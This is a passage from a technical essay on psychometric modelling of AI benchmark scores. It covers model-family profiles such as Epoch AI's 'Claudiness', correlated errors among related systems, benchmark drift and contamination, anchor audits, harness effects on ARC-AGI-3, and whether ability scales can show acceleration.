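| Strong at everything | α higher by 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| Specialised in coding | γ = +0.5 and −0.5 | 62% | 38% |

No family intercept can reproduce the last row, because every slope is positive and so raising α raises the expected score on both tests. The best intercept for the specialised family is zero, which leaves an error of 12 points on each test.

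A family's level and profile can be separated only if the analyst adds a constraint. With slopes of 1, raising all of a family's γ values by 0.1 and lowering its α by 0.1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the analyst usually makes each family's γ values average zero. The split then depends on which benchmarks are in the table. With three coding tests and one vision test, the specialised family would get a level of +0.25 even though its systems had not changed.

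The interaction also needs a lot of data. Ten families and 38 benchmarks give 380 values of γ, too many to estimate freely from the 1,324 scores behind the original Epoch scale. Partial pooling helps by shrinking these values towards zero. Another option is to write γ_fj as the benchmark's loading on a second ability multiplied by the family's position on that ability, which takes only 48 numbers. Because the interaction can be written this way, a family profile can appear as a second ability in a factor analysis that ignores developers.

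### Claudiness

Something like this happened in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and systems with at least eight scores. Epoch AI kept each system's best score across reasoning settings and filled in missing scores with weighted averages from the five nearest neighbours. It then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variance.

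The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it looks like general capability. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and seven benchmarks account for over 80% of its weight. The remaining components were consistent with noise.

| Benchmark | What systems do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
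| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Solve visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | −0.26 |

The analyst first read this as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics, but a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest systems were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

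The five systems lowest on the component all come from OpenAI, so it describes OpenAI's models as much as Anthropic's. With the signs reversed, it could equally be called "GPT-ness". The grouping is still striking because the analysis didn't use developers' names.

The gap-filling could have exaggerated this component. If a Claude system has no score on OSUniverse, its nearest neighbours probably include other Claude systems, and copying their scores makes the family look more uniform than it is. The random tables in a parallel analysis should go through the same gap-filling, but Epoch AI's method note doesn't say whether they did. This matters because the component was only borderline.

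Epoch AI uses the result to ask why one dimension explains so much, and describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on each.

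Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its systems exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence and suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for still correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a system.

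### Residuals by developer

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their one-ability model. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, Gemini systems did better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on multimodal tasks.

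Both analyses use essentially the same collection of scores, so this isn't independent confirmation of Claudiness. Their profiles also differ somewhat. Ho and colleagues summarise Claudiness as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, but SWE-bench Verified isn't among the seven benchmarks that dominate the component. Most of the positive weights are on tests of operating software over many steps. Weak vision is the part of the profile that both analyses clearly support.

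A family's average residual on a benchmark is a noisy estimate of γ, so it needs shrinking. Suppose three systems from one family beat their predictions on a benchmark by an average of 0.5 logits. With Zhu's noise estimate of 0.45 logits, the standard error of this average is 0.26. If κ is 0.2, the usual shrinkage weight is 0.37, which reduces the estimate to 0.19. At an expected score of 50%, the family's estimated advantage falls from 12 percentage points to 5. Charts of raw residuals therefore tend to make developers with few systems look more specialised than they are.

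### Family terms in fitted models

An earlier model already had family terms. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to predict how a large system would score from the results of a smaller one in the same family. They gave family f an ability on each skill k of

θ_fk = α_fk + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 (log s)(log t),

where s is the number of parameters and t the amount of training text. All families share the slopes, while each has its own intercept for each skill. With three skills, a family's three intercepts describe its level and a simple profile, and one system per family is enough to estimate them.

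Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, with only the smallest system of the test family in the training data. They treated base systems and their instruction-tuned versions as separate families, but never trained on one while testing on the other, to avoid leaking information. The predictions were about as good as or better than those of a version with a separate skill for every benchmark. For some benchmarks, one intercept shared by all families predicted nearly as well. They also had to drop the family intercepts when predicting scores on a test of agentic tasks, to avoid overfitting. Family terms are therefore worth including when there is enough data to estimate them, but they don't always improve predictions.

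A much larger study separates several kinds of relatedness. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed 4,287 open systems that people had submitted to the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025. The systems had taken six benchmarks. At the level of single questions, the model is

P = σ(aⱼ₀gᵢ + aⱼ₁sᵢₖ − dⱼ),

where g is general ability, s is an ability specific to benchmark k, and d is an intercept for the question. The two abilities are uncorrelated by assumption. Each is then the outcome of a regression on the logarithm of system size and the type of tuning, with a random effect for the contributor. "Contributor" means the account behind the submission, combined with whether the system and its base are still available.

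In a separate analysis of whole-benchmark scores, Hardy and colleagues split the variance among benchmarks, contributors, architectures, and types of tuning and deployment. Architecture is the closest of these to a model family. The level column shows each grouping's main effect, and the profile column shows its interaction with benchmarks.

| Grouping | Level | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 8.6% | 3.7% |
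| Architecture and generation | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Tuning and deployment | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Total | 14.7% | 11.5% |

Differences in benchmark difficulty account for another 43.1% of the variance, and 15.0% is residual. The rest comes from combinations of the groupings. Profiles matter nearly as much as levels here, so a model with only group intercepts would miss much of what related systems have in common. This is especially true for tuning, whose profile share is more than twice its level share.

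In the question-level regression, systems that use a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. They were 1.03 units lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between the two. The IFEval difference is stable across samples of questions, with a reliability of 0.99, but the MuSR difference has a reliability of only 0.47. Tuning was also not assigned at random, so these differences are associations.

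Model size mainly affects general ability. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in general ability, while most benchmark-specific factors hardly changed. The exception was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, whose specific factor rose by 0.52.

After the controls for size and tuning, contributors accounted for 3.0% of the variance in ability. This can't be compared directly with the 8.6% in the table, which is a share of the variance in raw scores. The 3.0% may also leave out differences in profile. The equations give each contributor a separate effect on every ability, but the code that Hardy and colleagues print appears to apply a single shift per contributor to all questions, which would capture only differences in level.

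Hardy and colleagues then ranked systems by the full model's estimates of general ability and compared that ranking with the leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.86. About 90% of the systems in the top tenth stayed there, but only one system in the top 1% did. Of the systems in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

They attribute the turnover at the top to noise in the leaderboard. Part of the turnover must come from replacing an average of six benchmarks with a general factor, which would reorder systems even if contributors had no effect. The top 1% is also only about 43 systems. If many of them are fine-tunes of the same few base models, their scores will be so close that almost any change of method reorders them. The result is good evidence that exact ranks at the top are unstable, but it doesn't show how much of the instability is due to model families.

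### Why relatives are not independent

A statistical model that ignores families assumes that two versions of Claude are no more related than Claude and GPT. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) contradicts this assumption. It measured how often two systems choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found substantially higher agreement between systems from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Agreement was also higher among accurate systems, so a family term won't remove all of the dependence between leading ones.

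The design effect shows how much information dependence costs. For n observations in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within groups, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses this formula for test prompts written from shared templates. The formula also applies to systems. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models classified the same software packages. Their answers correlated at about 0.52, so the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

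The uncertainty in a benchmark's difficulty depends on how correlated scores within a family remain after accounting for ability, and that correlation comes from the family's shared profile. Suppose 40 systems from eight families, five per family, have taken a benchmark. The noise variance of 0.45² is about 0.20, and if a κ of 0.2 supplies 0.04 of it, ρ is 0.2. The 40 scores then carry as much information as 22 independent ones, and the correct interval for the difficulty is 34% wider than one that ignores families.

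The same dependence can make some comparisons more precise. When two systems from one family take the same benchmarks, γ is the same for both and cancels out of their difference. It doesn't cancel when the systems come from different developers, so an analyst who ignores profiles will be overconfident about whether Claude beats GPT, even if the intervals are about right on average.

Counting models from the same family separately can also create or distort factors. Suppose there are ten families with one system each, and coding and vision scores are uncorrelated across them. One system is 1.5 standard deviations above average in coding and 1.5 below in vision. If its developer releases four more versions with the same scores and the analyst counts all five, the correlation between coding and vision falls from 0 to −0.39. A factor analysis could then find a factor with opposite loadings for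 coding and vision. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight, and counting near-identical systems separately inflates their weight in the same way.

Claudiness is vulnerable to this problem. Epoch AI merged reasoning settings but not successive releases, so the ten systems with the most extreme Claudiness scores include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of GPT-4o. Even a few duplicates can matter. In Zhu's leaderboard study, removing seven of the 96 configurations greatly raised the first factor's share of the common variance.

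Keeping one system per family is the simplest remedy, but it discards data and requires choosing which system to keep. For intervals, resampling whole families instead of single systems is better. For factors, the analyst can include γ in the model or check whether a factor still appears when each family has the same total weight. None of these makes the sample representative. As Kearns points out, developers may release only systems that did well in internal tests, so a family's average describes the systems its developer chose to release.

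### Does adjusting for family remove real ability?

One objection to family terms is that a family's systems may really be more capable because their developer has better data or training methods. Maia Polo and colleagues say that their family intercepts absorb hidden factors of this kind, such as data quality and post-training. If an analyst subtracts the intercept, the developer's systems lose credit for those advantages.

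The objection to subtracting the family term is valid, but a model can include the term without subtracting it. In the partial-pooling model, a system's total ability is α_f + βt + u, and only a family-adjusted figure leaves out α_f. The family term helps estimate the total, especially for systems with few scores. The four-axis index uses family information this way in its prior on successive releases.

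Total ability and adjusted ability can rank systems differently. Suppose two systems come out on the same day. The first belongs to a family with an intercept of 1.0 and is 0.2 above what its family and date predict. The second belongs to a family with an intercept of 0.2 and is 0.6 above its prediction. The first system's total ability is 0.4 higher, and total ability is the relevant figure for choosing a system or assessing its risks. The second system's adjusted ability is 0.4 higher, which would interest someone looking for a release that departed from its developer's record.

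Hardy and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They write that contributor variance is noise only if we are asking how much architecture explains, and that it becomes the object of study if we are asking which training practices work. Their discussion of rankings is less careful. It contrasts "underlying capability" with "ecosystem artifacts" as though contributor effects belonged wholly to the second, but a contributor who fine-tunes a system well makes it more capable.

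On an open leaderboard, hundreds of people fine-tune the same base systems, so Hardy and colleagues can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the contributor. These effects can't be separated for Claude or GPT, because one company controls the architecture, the data and the tuning. An adjusted figure for these systems would show only how a release compares with its developer's other releases, and we can't use the shares from the open leaderboard to work out how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's level comes from each source.

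The objection is harder to answer for profiles. If Claude systems score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the excess could reflect real skill at software work or familiarity with that kind of test. In either case, a general ability score leaves out most of the excess. A buyer who needs a coding system should add it back if it reflects real skill, but that can't be determined from the scores on that benchmark. New coding tests that the developer could not have trained on would help, because real skill should carry over to them.

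## Telling progress over time from change in the tests

Familiarity with a test can also grow over time, and the trend β in the partial-pooling model would then overstate progress. Scores can change with release date for three reasons. First, later systems may be more able, which is what β should measure. Second, a benchmark may work differently for later systems because its questions have leaked into their training data, developers have tuned their systems to that kind of test, or evaluators now run it with a different harness. Third, the table of scores changes as harder benchmarks replace old ones and evaluators test a different selection of systems.

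Linking lets an item response model compare scores over time even when the benchmarks in the table change, which a plain average can't do. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index soon after GPT-6 Astra came out, with harder tasks and more private questions, so averages from the two versions aren't comparable. But linking is less reliable if the early benchmarks mostly test knowledge and the late ones mostly test office work, because a rise in θ is then partly a comparison between different skills.

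Zhu's study of AI prices shows how a change in the set of listings can look like a trend. Most of the prices came from archived web pages, but those for August 2026 came from live pages, and the study identifies a listing partly by its source. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. The median price change was zero for the 203 systems with prices in both months. Yet adding August raised the estimated annual fall in log price at constant ability from 0.51 to 0.73. The first version of the study reported the higher figure, and Zhu now ends the main analysis in July.

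### Why scores alone can't separate ability from difficulty

To let a benchmark change over time, we can give it a separate difficulty for each cohort of systems, meaning those released in the same period:

yᵢⱼ = aⱼ(θᵢ − b_jc) + εᵢⱼ,

where c is the cohort of system i. Now add 0.5 to the ability of every later system and 0.5 to every difficulty that later systems face. No predicted score changes, and a steady drift would be just as invisible. If ability rises by 0.8 a year while every benchmark becomes 0.3 easier each year for new systems, an analyst who assumes stable tests will get an equally good fit with a trend of 1.1.

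The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem by assuming that each benchmark has one difficulty for all systems. If the benchmarks all become easier together, the index therefore treats the higher scores as greater capability in the later systems.

Schools can measure growth by testing the same pupils at ten and again at eleven. A released system with fixed weights doesn't change, and it has only one release date, so the trend depends entirely on comparisons between different systems. The trend therefore also reflects anything else that differs between the early systems and the late ones.

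Scores can show that benchmarks have drifted relative to one another. In an invented example, two cohorts take three tests, each with a slope of 1. The later cohort scores 1.0 logit higher on tests 1 and 2 and 1.6 logits higher on test 3.

| Assumption | Gain in ability | Change in difficulty, test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2 are stable | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Test 3 is stable | 1.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
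| Every test became easier | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

All the rows fit the scores equally well. The data show only that test 3 became 0.6 logits easier relative to the others. An analyst who looks for differential functioning between cohorts will flag either test 3 or tests 1 and 2, depending on which tests serve as the reference. A leak that affected all three tests equally would leave no sign.

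### Anchors, retests and fresh questions

The usual solution is to name some benchmarks as anchors and assume their difficulty stayed the same. Making this assumption means choosing one row of the table. We can't confirm that choice from the scores, so it needs outside support, such as evidence that the questions stayed private and nobody changed the harness.

A system with frozen weights has the same ability whenever someone tests it, so if its scores on two versions of a benchmark differ by more than chance, the benchmark changed. If ten old systems score 0.4 logits higher on average on the new version, and the slope is 1, the new version is about 0.4 logits easier, and the analyst can allow for that. Retesting old systems can detect changes that depend on the test date, such as new software or corrected questions, but it can't detect contamination, because that depends on when a system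 was trained, and an old system that never saw the leaked questions still hasn't seen them when someone retests it.

To check for contamination, the evaluator needs to give fresh questions to both old and new systems. Suppose later systems lead earlier ones by 1.6 logits on a benchmark's old questions but by only 1.0 on new questions of the same kind. Any overall difference in difficulty between the two sets cancels out because both groups of systems answer both sets. The extra 0.6 suggests that the later systems had more exposure to the old questions. Private questions serve the same purpose as long as they stay private. Neither method removes the effect of practice, since a system trained heavily on contest problems will also do better on new contest problems, but that improvement at least reflects a real skill.

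In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate better systems from better harnesses. They asked whether systems released since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview came out, improved more on hard tasks than their overall ability would predict. In METR's results, only tasks that take people over four hours clearly showed this. Success rates on them rose by 21 percentage points a year, while a Rasch model with fixed difficulties and rising ability predicts 13. Success rates on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 points a year before that date and 37 afterwards, but the model predicts 39 for the later period because these tasks had reached the steep part of its curve.

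That excess could come from the systems or from their harnesses, and we can't tell which from METR's data. When Meng and colleagues restricted the data to results from a single harness used in both periods, only one later system remained for the longest tasks.

Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, in which systems write code directly from a contest problem, without agent software. The data cover 66 systems and 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They used the easy and medium problems as anchors to estimate each system's ability, then held those estimates fixed while examining the hard problems. Later systems did 0.40 logits better on hard problems than predicted, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%.

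Resampling problems gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.67, while resampling whole families of systems gives −0.25 to 0.73. Leaving out OpenAI's systems cuts the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. The effect is fairly secure for the systems studied but may not hold for other developers' systems.

Meng and colleagues interpret the 0.40 logits as a real gain in capability, but a leak of the hard problems would appear the same way in the equation, as a lower difficulty for the later cohort. When they kept, for each system, only the problems published after its release, the uncorrected estimate rose to 0.67, so leaked problems are unlikely to explain the gain. This check uses only about 15% of the data and gives each system a different set of problems, so the sign of the estimate is more informative than its size.

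The comparison would be hard to repeat on a new benchmark because developers no longer offer the leading systems from before September 2024. On MathArena, which uses mathematics contests from 2025, each contest had at most two systems from the earlier period, so the effect couldn't be estimated. Evaluators could avoid this problem by running a fixed group of open-weight systems on every new benchmark, but these systems would usually be weaker than the leaders and so would provide little information about very hard tests.

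### An audit of ten anchors

Zhu's ability scale depends on ten anchor benchmarks. A benchmark qualified if it had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and if the scores of later systems had a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Zhu estimated the slopes and difficulties of these ten first, then held them fixed while placing the other 54 benchmarks and all the systems on the scale. This makes the link between old and new benchmarks explicit, but any drift in an anchor directly affects the scale.

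An audit planned before the estimation checked for such drift by testing whether the model fits an anchor's scores better when the anchor's difficulty can differ between cohorts. Saturation can look like drift because later systems are stronger and their scores bunch near 100%, so Zhu first allowed each anchor's curve to bend.

The main test compared systems released before a benchmark was published with systems released afterward, because only the later ones could have trained on its questions. This comparison was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because five had no scores from systems older than the benchmark, GSM8K had only one, and GPQA Diamond had only seven.

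A secondary test, possible for nine anchors, compared systems by release year. Six of the nine showed differential functioning: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC (AI2), GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Contamination would produce this pattern, but Zhu cautions that the cohorts differ in other ways.

The data contain two such differences. Developers are the main source of scores for five of the six flagged benchmarks, while Epoch AI or outside leaderboards supplied the scores for the other four anchors. A change in how developers run their tests could therefore look like a change in the benchmarks. Five of the six flagged benchmarks also test general knowledge, science or common sense, while the other four anchors cover harder mathematics, machine learning and long software tasks. If recent training has improved mathematics and coding more than general knowledge, the test would flag the difference even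 if no question had leaked.

Even with the six excluded, it is unclear whether the other four anchors stayed stable. The main test flagged WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons, the only three anchors it could check. Zhu kept them because only the secondary test determined which benchmarks to exclude. MATH Level 5 was the only one of the ten anchors that neither test flagged, and it narrowly passed the secondary test, with a p-value of 0.059.

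Zhu removed the six anyway and refitted the scale to see how much they mattered. Among 496 systems with prices, the old and new abilities had a rank correlation of 0.998, so the order of the systems hardly changed, but the distances between them did. Zhu measured the consequences with the price gradient from the regressions of price on ability.

| Treatment of ability | Gradient, ten anchors | Gradient, six removed | Annual fall in log price, ten anchors | Annual fall, six removed |
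|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The gradient roughly halves with point estimates or regression calibration, but falls by only a quarter with plausible values, the method Zhu had chosen in advance. Under that method, the estimated price fall slows by 0.17 a year (95% interval −0.32 to 0.67), so the exclusion may have made no difference.

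The gradient can halve while the ranking stays the same. For example, if one system costs 1.8 times as much as another, their log prices differ by 0.6. If the scale puts them 0.6 standard deviations apart, the gradient is 1.0, and if it puts them 1.2 apart, the gradient is 0.5. The more expensive system ranks higher in both cases.

Excluding the six anchors also reverses the gradient's trend, so that the premium for ability appears to grow over time instead of shrinking. With point estimates and all ten anchors, the gradient falls from 1.24 in the first 13-month window to 0.63 in the last. Without the six, it rises from 0.27 to 0.49.

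Noise is unlikely to explain much of the fall in the gradient. Removing the six benchmarks takes away 1,026 of the 4,605 scores, which makes the ability estimates less precise and flattens the gradient. But enough noise to halve the gradient would also have scrambled the ranking.

The overall rise in ability was less sensitive to the choice of anchors than the gradient was. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average ability of the systems on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six. This agreement is better evidence for the direction of progress than for its size. Each fit uses its own standard deviation as the unit, so these figures would not show a stretch of the whole scale.

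Zhu points out that the list of exclusions came from the audit itself, so the changed price results can't confirm that those six benchmarks were contaminated. The results do show that two scales can give almost identical rankings but different distances. An analyst who reports a rate of progress should therefore refit the scale with different anchors and compare the rates as well as the rankings.

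### When the questions change

Some changes in tests are easier to handle because evaluators have documented them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the 12 June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, in which Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43.

According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch also added scores on the new version for some earlier systems, which makes it possible to link the two versions. In the model, the corrected test should be a new item with its own difficulty and slope. If an analyst treats both versions as one item, later systems that took only the new version get higher ability estimates, and the trend β includes the effect of the correction.

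Faulty problems limit strong systems more than weak ones, so a change in difficulty alone doesn't describe their correction well. Suppose a fifth of a test's problems have wrong answer keys, so no system can get credit for them. A system that can solve 95% of sound problems scores 76%, and correcting the keys raises its score by 1.8 logits. A system that can solve 10% scores 8%, and the same correction raises its score by 0.25 logits. The old version therefore needs a ceiling below 100%, as in the 4PL model.

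Smaller corrections are easier to handle if the evaluator updates the old results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faulty problems found in January 2026. One had a grading error, so Epoch regraded the existing answers. The other was worded incorrectly, so Epoch fixed the wording and reran the problem on every system that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. Old and new systems are then scored on nearly the same test, so the model needs no extra term.

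SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests and signs of contamination. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 software problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 system did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that fixed every issue correctly might score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading systems had been trained on some of the problems.

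These two faults need different terms in the model. The bad tests create a ceiling for every cohort and hide progress near the top, while exposure lowers the difficulty for later cohorts and exaggerates progress. The faults can also interact, because a system that remembers the original fix may pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. A score well above 84% could therefore reflect memory more than skill.

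### When the harness changes

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, and its scores depend partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same system on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's systems the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a system saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the system's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

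The last column shows the gap between the two scores in logits. This gap is only a rough guide because the score is not a simple proportion of correct answers, and because small changes in a score near 100% change the gap a lot.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 3.7 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 3.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 6.7 |
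| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 4.6 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.4 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 4.0 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, both come from GPT-6 Astra, so the difference is not progress between systems. The harness also changes the effect of reasoning effort, which is large on the Standard harness and very small on the Provider Adapter.

The benefit varies by system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the system's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.4 logits. The games differ from those in Astra's test, but the gain is so much smaller than Astra's that a single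 fixed harness effect would probably fit badly. The statistical model needs a harness term that varies by system, and partial pooling could stabilise the estimates if enough systems had been tested with both harnesses.

Mixing harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The gain is 3.0 logits when both systems use the Standard harness and 9.4 in the mixed comparison. If an analyst entered the mixed scores under one benchmark, the model's ability estimates would include the extra 6.4 logits. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that raised the same model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to completing every level.

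OpenAI recommends testing with the settings in its own products because they match how people use the systems, but ARC Prize defends a standard setup without provider-specific settings as the fair basis for comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups and labels them separately.

The analyst should treat the harness as part of the test if the trend is meant to measure how much the AI models themselves have improved. Each harness then has its own difficulty, so the difficulty term accounts for differences between harnesses. If the trend is meant to measure what the products can do, the analyst should treat the harness as part of the system. Astra then has a separate ability for each harness, and β measures improvements in models and software together. This makes comparisons between developers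 harder to interpret, because the family term includes the effects of their adapters' different features.

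## Whether distances on the scale can show acceleration

To show that AI progress has sped up, an analyst has to compare one year's gain with another's, which assumes that a point gained low on the scale represents as much progress as a point gained high on it. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. A good ranking of systems doesn't guarantee this property, since Zhu's refit without six anchor benchmarks changed the distances between systems while barely changing their order.

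Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point jump on its Capabilities Index should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index.

### The same scores on two scales

Suppose the best systems of four successive years have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a Rasch scale. The best ability rises by one unit a year, so progress is steady. Squaring the abilities preserves their order but changes the yearly gains to 1, 3 and 5, so progress seems to accelerate.

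The scores can't show which version of the ability scale is right. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 2, so that P = σ(θ − 2). If we define a new ability φ = θ², then θ = √φ, and the curve P = σ(√φ − 2) gives exactly the same predictions.

| Year | Ability θ | Squared ability φ | Expected score on either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 73% |

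The same trick works with any transformation that preserves order, as long as the analyst changes every benchmark's curve to match.

METR's time horizons are a real example. In METR's model, ability is the logarithm of the horizon, so a steady rise in ability is exponential growth in the horizon in minutes. The same passes and failures can therefore be described as either steady or exponential progress.

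### What limits the choice of scale

Distances on the index depend on the Epoch model's assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve and that these curves differ only in position and slope. Squaring the scale breaks this assumption because the new curves are no longer logistic. If the benchmarks overlap enough, the assumption allows only the scale's zero point and unit to change, and neither change affects the ratio of two gains.

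The assumption can't be exactly true for benchmark averages. In the earlier example of a benchmark with half its questions at difficulty −2 and half at +2, moving from ability 3 to 4 raises the logit of the average score twice as much as moving from 0 to 1. An analyst who treated that benchmark as a single logistic item would mistake steady progress for a doubling in speed.

Predicting held-out scores helps only a little in choosing a scale. It can rule out a curve that fits badly, but the squared scale with its matching curves predicts every held-out score as well as the original does. Curves that differ in shape, such as the logistic curve and the cut-off straight line that Ho and colleagues compared, can also be hard to tell apart. Scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark are equal steps in ability under the logistic curve but shrinking steps under the line. Overlap with harder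 benchmarks reduces this disagreement.

An outside unit such as human time gives distances a meaning that doesn't depend on the curve. Two hours is twice one hour. But this doesn't show whether going from one hour to two is as big an advance in skill as going from ten to twenty. Zvi reports in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity to help pace AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a system is about the next piece of a text. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, and a steady fall in loss is a constant percentage fall in perplexity, so this measure also requires a choice between a quantity and its logarithm.

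Supporters of the Rasch model argue that it solves the problem because its logit is a true interval unit. When all slopes are equal, one more logit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. They add that analysts can test the claim by checking whether the items fit the model.

AI benchmarks don't fit the Rasch model well enough to use this argument. With the slopes that Epoch AI gives, ten index points multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that equal distances on the scale are equal amounts of ability. The Rasch model can also be written with ability as e^θ, so that the odds of success are ability divided by difficulty. Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and steady progress turns into acceleration without any change in the fit. The psychologist Joel Michell objects more generally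 that psychometricians assume mental traits are quantities instead of testing whether they are. The Rasch model does give equal distances in log-odds, but the scores can't determine whether to measure ability in log-odds or odds.

### The trend of 0.55 units a year

On their own scale, Ho and colleagues find that the ability of record-setting systems rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 points on the index. Adding the sparse scores from before 2023 lowers the estimate to 0.42.

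They convert this rate into time horizons, but their text gives a doubling time of about five months while a footnote gives four. Their formula, exp(3.69C − 4.58), supports the footnote. A rise of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so the doubling time is

12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 4.1 months.

Five months would need a rate of 0.45, the bottom of the interval. The top of the interval gives 3.4 months.

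The forecast for October 2028 has a similar problem. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to an ability of about 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks. At 4.4, the formula gives about 1,920 hours, which is 48 40-hour weeks or 11 weeks of work around the clock. Each extra 0.1 units of ability lengthens the horizon by 45%, so small errors in the ability trend change the forecast a lot. The formula is also based on systems with horizons of a few hours at most.

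### An alarm for sudden acceleration

Ho and colleagues also designed a test to detect an acceleration soon after it starts. They fit two joined straight lines to the abilities of record-setting systems and estimate the date of the break from the data. If the second slope is more than a set multiple of the first, they count it as an acceleration.

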